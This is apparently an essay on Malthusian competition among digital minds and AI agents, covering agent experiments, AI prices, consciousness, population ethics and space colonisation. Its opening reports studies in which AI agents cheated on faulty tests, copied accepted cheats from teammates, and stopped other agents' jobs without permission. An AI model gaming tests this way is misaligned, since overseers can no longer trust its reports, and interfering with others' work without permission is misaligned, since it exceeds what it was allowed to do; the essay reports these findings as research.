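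In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34 per cent) cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds.

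Part of the explanation is that agents learned from the record a method that worked, when every honest solution had failed. But the label also affected their behavior, so they seem to have treated acceptance as permission.

The agents were teammates rather than rivals, and none multiplied or went bankrupt, so none of this is selection. But it shows that behaviour can spread through a population much faster than any lineage could grow. How long the habit lasted depended on what the next agent inherited. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. Fresh agents who took over with only written notes cheated 39 per cent of the time. A copy of a digital mind would inherit the whole conversation, so the 70 per cent figure seems the better guide to how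 copies would behave.

Cheating did not spread to every agent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one set-up with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from a teammate, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

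### Sharing a budget

Agents in a Malthusian economy would compete for a limited supply of computing power. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave groups of 4 to 16 agents a shared overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Each agent worked for a different researcher. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents who could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent. Without messages, teams achieved 7 per cent.

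Passivity was a bigger problem than agents interfering with each other. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, though Opus 5 agents never did. But trials with such interference usually scored higher than those without, so it can hardly explain the teams' poor results.

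Fairly simple changes improved the teams' results. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own, and the Claude teams did better at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed a single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. In another test, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic calendar. Three instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent. Much of the waste therefore came from confusion about who should do what, which would also affect agents whose values don't conflict. Rivals that want growth for its own sake would be a harder problem, and these experiments included none.

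### When selection favours cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that competing agents can sustain cooperation. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games in which selfish play leaves everybody worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The recent models nearly always defected when they played only once.

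Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that the same players met repeatedly, could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance, or could sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what each did. The researchers also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best, so that successful models became more common over 1,000 steps.

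The table shows average scores, on a scale where 0 per cent means that everyone defects and 100 per cent that everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection worsened outcomes under one set of rules and greatly improved them under the others. When the game was played only once, selection eliminated GPT-4o, an older model that still cooperated about half the time. Repeating the game reversed this because, as with the two lineages that expect to deal ten times, a defector risked losing the gains from later rounds. With these payoffs and a partner that never cooperates again after a defection, cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is above 50 per cent, and here it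 was 80 per cent.

Cooperation was much harder to sustain among strangers. When players changed partners every round and could only look up one another's past behaviour, scores reached just 23 to 32 per cent. A labour market with millions of interchangeable copies may resemble this setting more than a long partnership. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that universal defection remains a stable outcome under every arrangement, so good rules make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

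An earlier experiment suggests that the starting population matters too. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents donate resources that doubled in value for the recipient, and kept the best-scoring half for the next generation. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation grew over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably grow among those built on Gemini 1.5. New agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors, so differences in how the models write strategies may explain part of the result.

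These results support Millidge's argument that competition can lead to cooperation when agents meet again or can make binding agreements. They also support the readers who doubted that such cooperation would involve caring about anyone, because the models mostly justified their choices by their own score and by how other players would respond. But no player in CoopEval could switch off another player or take its savings, so the games don't model the weak position of a copy that rents its hardware from someone stronger.

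### Falling prices for machine work

Companies already sell the work of AI models by the token. In the Epoch AI article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75 per cent accuracy cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

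The wage model from earlier predicts that the price of a copy's work will fall to its running cost. Falling prices fit that prediction but do not confirm it, because running costs have also fallen quickly, and even a company without rivals would normally lower its prices in response. The timing of the price declines is more informative. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach that level, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium at first, until competition and better technology remove it.

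How fast prices fall depends heavily on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold fall per year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices for more than 3,000 models and found that the price of a given quality fell by only about half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling altogether, because newer models write so many more tokens while they reason. This matters for any human who competes with the models, since employers compare the cost of finished work, not of tokens.

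Prices may also be below cost for now. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in prices could come from a subsidy that will end.

Even exact figures for prices and costs would cover only copies that someone else owns. Today's models earn no wage, so low prices don't make them poorer, and the companies that run them receive the revenue. Those companies also decide how many copies to run, and they start another whenever a customer will pay enough for the work. In Hanson's story, the number of lawyers depends instead on which of them are willing to be copied.

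## Whether leisure, pleasure and consciousness would survive, and what the result would be worth

The experiments with language models measured what agents do and earn. They could not measure how competition affects enjoyment or consciousness, because nobody knows whether the models have either. Whether enjoyment and consciousness would survive depends on what they contribute to a mind's work, and on whether something else could do the same job with fewer resources.

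### How a rich society could lose its inhabitants

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", Bostrom's dystopia of outsourced thinking, advances in neuroscience let engineers isolate modules of an uploaded mind, such as the one that does arithmetic, and connect them to modules of other minds. The modules may need training before they can communicate. Those that follow a common standard fit more partners and therefore earn more, so designers adopt it. If several standards survive, some modules specialise in translating between them.

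An upload can then rent abilities it used to have, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals may manage even its personal affairs. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and Bostrom expects more efficient uploads to displace them over time. The final society could be richer and more intricate than any today but contain nobody whose welfare matters.

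Removing self-awareness from a mind while keeping its intellect may be hard. A reader of Caplan's Econlib review suggested that engineers would simply do this. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be cut out while leaving the rest working. The reader answered that anyone able to emulate a brain would soon know far more, because they could experiment on an endless supply of copies. That seems right in the long run, though the first emulations could well come before that knowledge does.

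Trade between modules also has costs. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because it is expensive to find a supplier and agree on terms for every task. If a mind can do a calculation for 5 and an outside module charges 2, renting the module saves money only if explaining the problem costs less than 3. Arithmetic is easy to explain, but deciding whether to trust a particular client may depend on ten years of memories, which the mind would have to hand over with the question. Hanson points out in the Econlib discussion that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. Outsourcing would therefore probably begin with narrow tasks and slow down when it reached tasks that require judgement.

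Bostrom raises a similar possibility. A mathematics module might have to fit the language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, in which case the most efficient unit would be about as broad as a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to count on this. Human-like minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurology. Engineers who can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them might find a very different design that works better.

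Less efficient minds would not disappear at once. As with the lineage that spends money on music, their fate depends on how much slower they grow and whether they can keep their property. A conscious mind that hires modules to help it is still conscious, just as an accountant who uses a calculator is. Consciousness would be lost only if the minds that hire modules eventually had nothing left to do, or if modules started buying from one another with no conscious customer.

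Even then, the modules might be conscious as a group. Bostrom notes that people usually assume a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of its members. But employees exchange only speech and documents, whereas connected modules might exchange data as freely as the regions of one brain do. Whether a colony of them would form one large conscious mind or none depends on what consciousness is.

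### What consciousness might do for a mind

Carlsmith defends the possibility of digital consciousness in Forethought's interview *Consciousness and Competition*. In his thought experiment, someone's brain turns out to be a computer made of gold, and engineers run the same algorithm on a computer made of silver. The silver version would behave identically and would conclude by the same process that it was conscious, since no step in the computation depends on the gold. Carlsmith finds this persuasive but warns that a biological brain may not be a computer in the same sense, and that engineers might be unable to replace its parts one at a time without changing how it works.

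He also argues that consciousness must have physical effects, because people talk about it. If it had no influence on what anyone said, their reports would not be evidence that it exists. Selection acts on what minds do and the resources they use, so competition could preserve consciousness if it helps a mind work, or remove it if it uses resources without helping. If it has no effects and uses no resources, its survival depends entirely on the traits that accompany it.

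Scientific theories differ on what consciousness does. According to *global workspace theory*, most processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of them at once. This lets memory, language and planning work on the same problem. A digital mind with varied tasks would need something similar, so on this theory competition would probably preserve consciousness in general-purpose workers. A narrow arithmetic module would not be conscious, but a colony of modules that share information through a common hub might be.

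*Higher-order theories* hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Keeping track of its own states helps a mind notice when it is unsure and check its answer, but one supervising program might do the checking for thousands of workers that don't monitor themselves.

Predictive processing theories describe the brain as constantly predicting its inputs and correcting its errors. Nearly any capable agent has to predict, so prediction seems likely to survive competition. It is harder to say which predictions are conscious. Some researchers emphasise predictions about the state of one's own body, but software may have no body to regulate.

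Another possibility is *integrated information theory*, which identifies consciousness with a certain causal structure in the physical system, whatever task the system performs. Its leading proponents conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it simulated a whole brain. If so, competition among uploads on ordinary hardware could eliminate very little consciousness, because they would have had almost none from the start.

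People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often point to objects there when asked to guess. They rarely use this information without prompting. Researchers dispute whether these patients lack all visual awareness, but the condition suggests that much perception can happen without it, and that initiative may be harder to separate from consciousness.

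Carlsmith thinks AI systems may develop consciousness because training gives them problems like those that brains evolved to solve, including how to model themselves and their surroundings. But he also compares them to a machine with wings and a beak, built by someone who does not understand flight, which would look like a bird but probably would not fly. Consciousness might be only one of several ways to solve the problems that brains faced, or a by-product that evolution never needed, so AI systems might solve the same problems without being conscious.

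The reward for finding a cheaper solution would be large. A reader of Hanson's post *Alexander on Age of Em* imagined researchers who modify an em so that it does the same work with 10 per cent less computing power. If the old em costs 100 to run, the new one costs 90, and its owner can pay the researchers 5 and still undercut every rival by 5. If consciousness accounted for that tenth of the cost, competition would remove it by accident, even if nobody disliked it or knew where it was. Competition in the token market removed accuracy from language model agents in much the same way.

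Pleasure and pain could disappear before consciousness does. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit representation of its goals than with a system of feelings. Such a mind could perceive and plan consciously without anything ever feeling good or bad to it. Whether its life could go well is a separate question from whether consciousness survives.

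Self-modelling seems likely to last in minds that negotiate, invent or run organisations, but it is far less clear that it guarantees consciousness. Carlsmith takes seriously, but struggles to believe, a deflationary view on which someone who knew everything about how a mind works would have no further fact to discover, and would only have to decide whether to call it conscious. The decision would still matter, because people's concern for a mind often depends on the answer.

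### How much rest a worker needs

A conscious worker might still have no free time, though human evidence suggests that this would be inefficient. How We Get To Next's *The Way We Work* reports psychologist Anders Ericsson's observation that successful musicians and athletes can concentrate fully for only about four hours a day, often in hour-long sessions with breaks. It also describes a 2009 study in which people who worked 55 hours a week did worse on some mental tasks than people who worked 40. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

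Hanson uses similar evidence against the idea that ems would work without pause. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he writes that breaks improve productivity whether or not the worker is well motivated. A wandering mind also finds problems and opportunities that a focused one overlooks, and workers who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships with colleagues.

The short-lived copies that Hanson expected to do most em work would avoid some of these limits. If an owner saved a mind just after a holiday and started every copy from that point, millions of workers could remember a holiday that only the original mind took.

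This loses each copy's experience, as does resetting minds to preserve their values. Leisure is therefore most likely to survive among minds whose recent experience is too valuable to discard, though they might not get much of it. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Someone who works 75 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has 37 waking hours a week left. People who worked such hours still lived human lives, but few would choose to live that way now.

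### Whether efficient work would feel good

How we imagine we would feel living such a life is a poor guide to how an em would feel. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an owner could change an em's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. If owners only want to maximise their returns, they will give ems whatever mood makes them most productive, whether or not it suits the ems' circumstances.

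Surveys give some reason for hope. People around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of recent emotions find that good feelings outweigh bad ones, with a balance of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness has usually helped people succeed, it might help ems too. But Bostrom points out that what helped hunter-gatherers may not help modified minds in a virtual office. Perhaps people evolved to be cheerful because it made them look healthy and well liked. An owner who doesn't need ems to give that impression might earn more from ems that are anxiously fixated on avoiding mistakes.

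Bostrom compares the bad case to running on a steep treadmill when the next break is 49 years away and will also be the runner's death. In the good case, the most productive mood is joyful eagerness. Ems would then enjoy their work, live in cheap virtual palaces without illness or injury, and have an economy that could be close to paradise. Bostrom does not claim to know which case is more likely.

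Caplan and Hanson disagree about whether owners of digital minds would motivate them with fear. Caplan asks why owners would not use hunger, pain or the threat of death. He argues that employers rarely hurt free workers today because the workers would leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. He notes that slaves in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were not known for high productivity, and argues that torture would hardly make the few hundred most productive people alive more productive.

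Hanson's evidence covers more than a single weapons programme, but it comes from workers whose minds nobody could edit. Fear may make people resentful or unable to think, and an owner who could adjust a digital mind's fear without those side effects might get different results. One reason for cautious optimism is that the routine jobs in which fear works best are probably also the easiest for software without feelings, so conscious minds might be left with work that rewards interest and initiative.

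### Play as proof of quality

People also dance, tell jokes and throw parties, and some of these habits may survive because they impress others. Biologists call a display a *costly signal* if it is hard to fake because it takes more resources than anyone without the advertised quality can spare. The usual example is the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can sustain. Bostrom considers whether play, or even consciousness, could persist among digital minds for the same reason.

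He is sceptical, partly because many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor could also inspect a digital mind directly, which would give better evidence than a display, much as professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches. If a festival that costs 50 and an audit that costs 1 prove the same thing, a lineage saves 49 by choosing the audit. A lineage that values its privacy could refuse the audit, but lenders might then assume it had something to hide.

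An auditor can check a digital mind's bank balance without running the mind, but may have to see what it produces to judge how funny or inventive it is. This gives displays of humor and invention some protection from being replaced by audits. Copying weakens that protection, because one successful display could certify a million identical copies.

Displays that survive may still not be worth having. Bostrom's example is the Kwakiutl potlatch, a ceremony in which rival chiefs of the American Northwest destroyed vast amounts of wealth in public. A competition to waste computing power would lack the value of humour and music, which make life better regardless of any impression they create.

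### Whether the most copied people would be robot-like

Much of this assumes that ems would resemble ordinary people. In his Econlib review, Caplan objects that owners would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humanity. He asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend money frightening them into obedience. He expects people to treat ems more like video game characters than like other mammals.

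Hanson thinks this misjudges which workers are productive. To test the disagreement, he asked Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan judged 80 per cent of their content wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent from Caplan's notes, and attributed half of that to Caplan's assumption that ems are literally robot-like, never disagree with one another and form groups only on command.

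Caplan's argument seems right for jobs in which an owner can specify exactly what to do. It is less convincing for Hanson's contract lawyer, who would be a poor negotiator if she never disagreed with anybody. Even the humblest workaholic is a person, who may enjoy the work, worry about it and have opinions. Choosing among existing people can change the mix of personalities, but producing a worker with no personality would require editing minds.

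In a review that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander predicts that owners would almost immediately suppress ems' sex drive and give them stimulants, until the ems never had or wanted a thought about anything except the task in front of them. Hanson answers that existing mental traits survived because they helped people compete, so an engineer would usually do better to adapt them than to start again. He defends this only for the early em era and offers no assurances about the long term. The two positions are therefore partly compatible, since recognisable people could do most of the work at first and give way to edited ones as engineers learned what they could remove.

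Evidence that ems were conscious might not change how owners treated them. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith observes that most people readily accept that a pig in a slaughterhouse feels pain, yet factory farming continues. He worries that people would grow fond of AIs with charming personalities and ignore the many others that work out of sight.

### Many poor lives or a few rich ones

In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson defends the em era by saying it might contain far more creatures "who consider their lives worth living" and be better able to prevent the extinction of civilisation. He asks readers to study what ems enjoy and take pride in before rejecting them, as a parent should study a child's life before disowning the child, but he does not insist that everyone who studies ems must approve of them.

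He also points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that no parent would find this comforting if it described their own child's future. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that surveys of people in poverty do not support a romantic view of life on very little. The surveys undermine the claim that subsistence is harmless because it was once normal, but they are weaker evidence about ems, whose poverty need not include hunger, cold or disease.

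Alexander's objection would remain even if nobody were in pain. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argues that harsh competition between minds that can edit themselves and others would strip away love, family, art and hobbies, because these are not directly the most productive use of resources. Hanson replies that Alexander holds a demanding job, writes long essays in his spare time, and is the kind of person an em economy would copy. If work-centred lives had no value, many of the people we most admire would have wasted theirs. This is a good answer to the claim that only leisure matters, but it does not address the fear that editing would remove what makes such a worker's life more than work.

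Carlsmith doubts that minds clever enough to win the competition would also understand what is good and act on it, even if moral truths exist and motivate those who grasp them. He imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes one more powerful. Strong enough selection would favour minds that were good at mathematics in general but mistaken, or weak-willed, in that area. It could likewise favour clever minds that were mistaken about morality or too weak-willed to act on it.

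Bostrom objects that if efficient work is miserable, the result could be far worse than the poverty Malthus described, and that even if the work is pleasant, the same resources might have supported something much better. Reproductive success also doesn't make the winners more deserving. For example, a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that wouldn't make its victory good.

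Comparing a large, poor population with a small, rich one requires some way to combine the welfare of different lives. The better world is the one with the greater total welfare on the *total view*, and the one with more welfare per life on the *average view*. A *critical-level view* subtracts a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding up the results, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that amount.

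A hypothetical population divides 1,000 units of income equally. A life at an income of 1 has zero welfare, so it is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Welfare rises with the natural logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. The critical level is 0.5.

| Minds | Income each | Average welfare | Total welfare | Total above critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
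| 10 | 100 | 4.61 | 46 | 41 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 230 | 180 |
| 223 | 4.48 | 1.50 | 335 | 223 |
| 368 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 368 | 184 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 95 | −355 |

Of these worlds, the best has ten minds on the average view, 223 on the critical-level view and 368 on the total view. If a mind costs 1.11 to run and nobody limits copying, the population grows to 900, which is too many on all three views. Even on the total view, copying should stop when each mind still has 2.7 times the income that makes a life neutral.

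This result depends on each new mind in the table taking income from the others. It therefore differs from the problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion* in 1984. Under the total view, a sufficiently large number of lives barely worth living is better than any given number of excellent lives, because its total wellbeing is greater. That comparison gives the larger population whatever resources it needs.

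A digital mind's welfare might not depend on its income. If owners can give every worker a joyful mood at no extra cost, a copy that earns only its subsistence cost might have a welfare of 3. On the total and critical-level views, it would then be best to run as many copies as resources allow, while on the average view the number of equally happy copies wouldn't matter. If the most profitable mood is dread, with a welfare of −1, each further copy makes the world worse on the total view and worse still on the critical-level view. A large population therefore supports Hanson's case only if life at subsistence cost is good enough.

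Each view also has awkward implications. On the average view, adding miserable people counts as an improvement if everyone already alive is even more miserable. With a critical level of 0.5, it is better to add 100 people whose welfare is −1 than 1,000 whose welfare is 0.1, because the first group lowers the total by 150 and the second lowers it by 400. Some philosophers avoid such sums by denying that people who never exist lose anything. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* took the opposite view, arguing that limiting births to keep everyone rich means abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet exist.

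### Whether consent counts when minds are selected for giving it

Hanson appeals to the creatures' own judgement that their lives are worth living. But a labour market could select for minds that make that judgement. If 99.9 per cent of people refused to be copied, copies of the rest could still supply the whole market, and every worker would come from someone who agreed.

The originals may not have considered what life would be like for the copies. Another participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion pointed out that some egoists would not identify with their copies, and so would allow copying with almost no assurances about what would happen to them. Such an original agrees to something that will happen to someone else. Hanson's lawyer, by contrast, makes a copy only if she expects it to find its life worth living.

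Copies may agree to the work for different reasons. The willing few may love it, in which case a life that would be terrible for most people is good for them. Or they may be bad at judging their own interests, or engineers may have edited them until they stopped refusing. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that pays its AIs but designs them to willingly hand the money back.

However, selection alone cannot make consent worthless. Evolution selected humans for wanting to stay alive, and people still trust their own sense that life is worth living. It seems to matter more whether a mind would have refused if the work had been bad for it. A mind chosen because it enjoys drafting contracts might object if the job became miserable, but a mind edited to agree to anything would not, so its agreement is not evidence that its life is going well.

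One way to find out whether a digital worker is content is to offer it alternatives. Carlsmith mentions that Anthropic lets its Claude models end certain conversations, and stresses that such choices must be real, so that a system that asks for free time gets it. He also hopes that researchers will learn to tell from a model's internal workings whether it believes what it reports. That could expose a worker who only pretends to be content, but it would not settle whether sincere contentment counts if an owner installed it.

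Bostrom suggests an escape hatch through which minds could choose oblivion if life became permanently worse than nothing. This would protect any mind that could use it, unless its owner restarted a saved copy. But minds that leave stop copying themselves, so over time the population would consist of minds that stay. Some would stay because they were happy, and others because they were too afraid of death to leave.

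## Whether the state would be permanent

How bad Malthusian competition would be depends largely on whether it could end, because a miserable economy that lasts two years is a far smaller problem than one that lasts as long as the stars. The usual reason for thinking it could not end is that it is an *equilibrium*, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. If one lineage stopped copying itself, another would take the next vacant machine.

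But an equilibrium can end in ways this definition doesn't cover. Several lineages might change their behaviour together, or a war or an invention might change which behaviour is most successful. When Tewolde and colleagues let language models sign contracts in games, universal defection remained an equilibrium, but most of the models cooperated. Pre-industrial England was probably close to a Malthusian equilibrium before it escaped through industrialisation.

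Showing that a state is absorbing is much harder than showing that it is metastable (long-lasting but not permanent), because it requires ruling out every path out of the state. Suppose competition is metastable, with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of ending in each century. Its chance of surviving n centuries is 0.999^n, which falls to a half after 693 centuries, or about 69,000 years, and to about 1 in 22,000 after a million years.

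The state could last forever only if the chance of exit kept shrinking, fast enough that all the future chances added up to a finite total. If the 0.1 per cent chance halved every 10,000 years, the total would be about 0.145, and the state would have an 87 per cent chance of never ending. (In practice, "never" means not before the usable energy runs out.) Anyone who claims the state would be permanent therefore has to explain what would keep lowering the chance of exit.

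If escaping the state requires some mind to think of a particular idea, the chance of escape depends on the amount of thinking done, not the number of years that pass. If that chance is 0.1 per cent per century of thinking at human speed, the state would have a half-life of only 69 calendar years for minds that run a thousand times faster.

### Why competition might keep going

Bostrom argues that a state or alliance may be able to control evolution within its own borders but still has to compete with its neighbours. If it spends resources on enjoyment while they spend theirs on growth, selection acts among states and alliances instead, and the neighbours outgrow it until it becomes marginal, dies out or abandons the policy. He adds that this may happen quite soon when the competitors are uploads, because they reproduce so quickly.

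Fast copying would also undo the effects of most disasters. The Black Death made English workers richer for generations because the population recovered slowly. If a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of digital minds but left their hardware intact, ten doublings would restore their numbers. At one doubling a month, the survivors' prosperity would last ten months. If the catastrophe also destroyed 99.9 per cent of the hardware, the survivors might not prosper at all, since each would have no more hardware than before.

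Distance might also prevent anyone from stopping the competition. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) predicts that intelligent life will eventually resemble "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain", because nobody can govern a galaxy when orders travel no faster than light. It adds that even a galactic government would have to allow this, since survival requires energy and an ultimate limit on converting matter into energy would mean extinction. The argument from distance is harder to dismiss than this second argument, which is weak because a government could limit how fast minds use matter, or how many minds share it, without ever forbidding them to use more.

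### How competition might end without a plan

Hanson bases his estimate that the em era would last a year or two on the history of economic growth. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he says the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging and every thousand years under farming, and now doubles every 15 years. *A Post-Em-Era Hint* estimates that foraging lasted about two million years, farming 7,000 to 10,000 years, and industry 160 to 240 years. Each era therefore contained roughly 7 to 16 doublings. If an em economy doubled every month, the same number of doublings would take 7 to 16 months.

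In the post, Hanson also looks for clues about what might come next. Roughly midway through each past era, people gained a new way to calculate and a new way to communicate. Foragers acquired reasoning and language, farmers acquired mathematics and writing, and industrial societies acquired computers and the telegraph. Ems might develop a language for expressing brain states, which would let them share thoughts and use extra hardware to work on them. Or they might develop markets for betting on combinations of events, which would pool what many ems believe. These are, as Hanson says, crude speculations from three data points.

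Either invention could end the em era without ending competition. But minds that can read one another's thoughts can check one another's promises, so such inventions could make it easier to leave the Malthusian state.

War could also end the competition, through the same wartime coalition that Bostrom thinks might shelter some eudaemonic agents. Today's alliances shift, and a victorious coalition usually falls apart. But if its members had bound themselves permanently, with mind scans to verify the commitment and some way to keep their motives from changing, the coalition could outlast its victory and enforce basic laws on all of them. It would then be a kind of singleton, even if nobody had set out to create one.

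Bostrom calls this a costly and risky detour. There would be casualties, and the rivals would spend heavily on weapons and security and miss chances to cooperate. It also works only if nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. A victorious alliance would still have to regulate its members so that none evolved into a challenger. The alliance might also consist mostly of power maximisers, and then ending the competition would do little for anyone else.

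One power might also come to dominate the others without fighting. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that the energy available in space could be a billion times what the Earth receives from the Sun. A country or company that claimed this energy first could outgrow the others.

If competition can give way to a singleton, the share of the future spent in competition depends on how often singletons collapse. Suppose competition has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of giving way to a singleton, and a singleton has a 0.01 per cent chance per century of collapsing. In the long run, the world would spend about one-eleventh of its time in competition. If singletons never collapsed, competition would eventually end permanently.

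A singleton has an advantage here because it can work on its own survival. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests it could give every colonist it sends out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and require all their descendants to share that desire. The laws could also demand stricter checks on new minds as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. Permanence needs the chance of exit to shrink in this way. A singleton that could not yet do all this reliably could put off colonising space until it could.

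Unlike a singleton, meaning a single power in control of everything, a state of competition has no one in charge who can preserve it. Each power can use error correction and backups to keep its own goals from changing, but these don't keep the balance between powers stable. The one natural defence of competition is that rivals can unite against any power that is about to win. They would have to succeed every time, because one failure would be enough for a singleton to form and end the competition.

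### The race for empty space

The case for permanence may be stronger in space, where rivals could be too far apart for anyone to conquer or police them all. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists spreading outward from one place. The useful resources are in "oases" such as stars, separated by nearly empty space. A "seed" lands at an oasis, builds up a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first.

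Suppose a colony has R resources to spend when it launches, each seed costs C, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey. The number of new colonies it can expect to found is

G = R / (C × A).

If R is 1,000, C is 1 and A is 10, a colony founds 100 others. But it could advance faster by launching earlier, with only 100 resources, and sending faster seeds of which only one in a hundred survived, which would reduce G to 1. Colonists who launched even earlier or sent even faster seeds would die out, while more cautious ones would fall behind. After enough generations, the colonists at the front are those who travel as fast as they can while still replacing themselves, and on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found another.

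In the model, sturdy seeds are also very valuable. A trillion plain seeds are worth only as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. Each doubling of the distance reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root, so frontier colonists would devote much of their resources to shielding.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes colonists near the front who spend little on luxuries, because those resources could go into faster growth or faster seeds. They do not care what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. He thinks they could still find value and happiness in their lives.

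This account also explains how control could break down over large distances. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after any colonists who leave without permission. Once growth slows and technology stops improving, the pursuers lose this advantage and may never catch up. If colonists with varied enough values get away, threats and rewards from home no longer affect them. Bostrom's plan of delaying colonisation until every colonist is reliably loyal addresses this problem, but it fails if a single group leaves early.

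Hanson makes many assumptions, including that seeds must stop often to refuel, that colonists pass on their habits, and that conquering an occupied oasis is not worthwhile. He estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that this package of assumptions applies well to at least 5 per cent of people's descendants in a million years. This modest claim concerns only the region near the edge.

Most of the colonised volume would be far behind the edge. If frontier behaviour extends 1,000 light years behind a front that has travelled a million light years in every direction, it occupies about 0.3 per cent of the volume, and what happens in the rest depends on whether anybody stays there.

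If every colonist keeps moving outward with the frontier, the interior contains abandoned colonies and failed seeds. Hanson compares it to a forest after a fast wildfire that has burned the kindling but left the tree trunks. But a colony can leave a few settlers behind with almost no loss of speed, so selection opposes this only weakly. Those settlers could repopulate the whole area and hold it against later arrivals. The dominant values in the interior would depend on which frontier colonists had left settlers behind, and with what wishes.

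This greatly weakens the idea that the race would make all of space Malthusian. Selection would be intense at the edge but could leave fairly arbitrary values almost everywhere else. Hanson expects local selection among the settlers eventually, but does not predict its results.

### How much the race would burn

Competing first and enjoying later could also work in this race. A civilisation that wants happy lives needs its probes to carry instructions for what to do after the race, which a rival that wants only to expand does not need. But these instructions would be tiny compared with the other information a probe must carry. If the extra load slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years, and luck with dust and the spacing of stars would matter far more.

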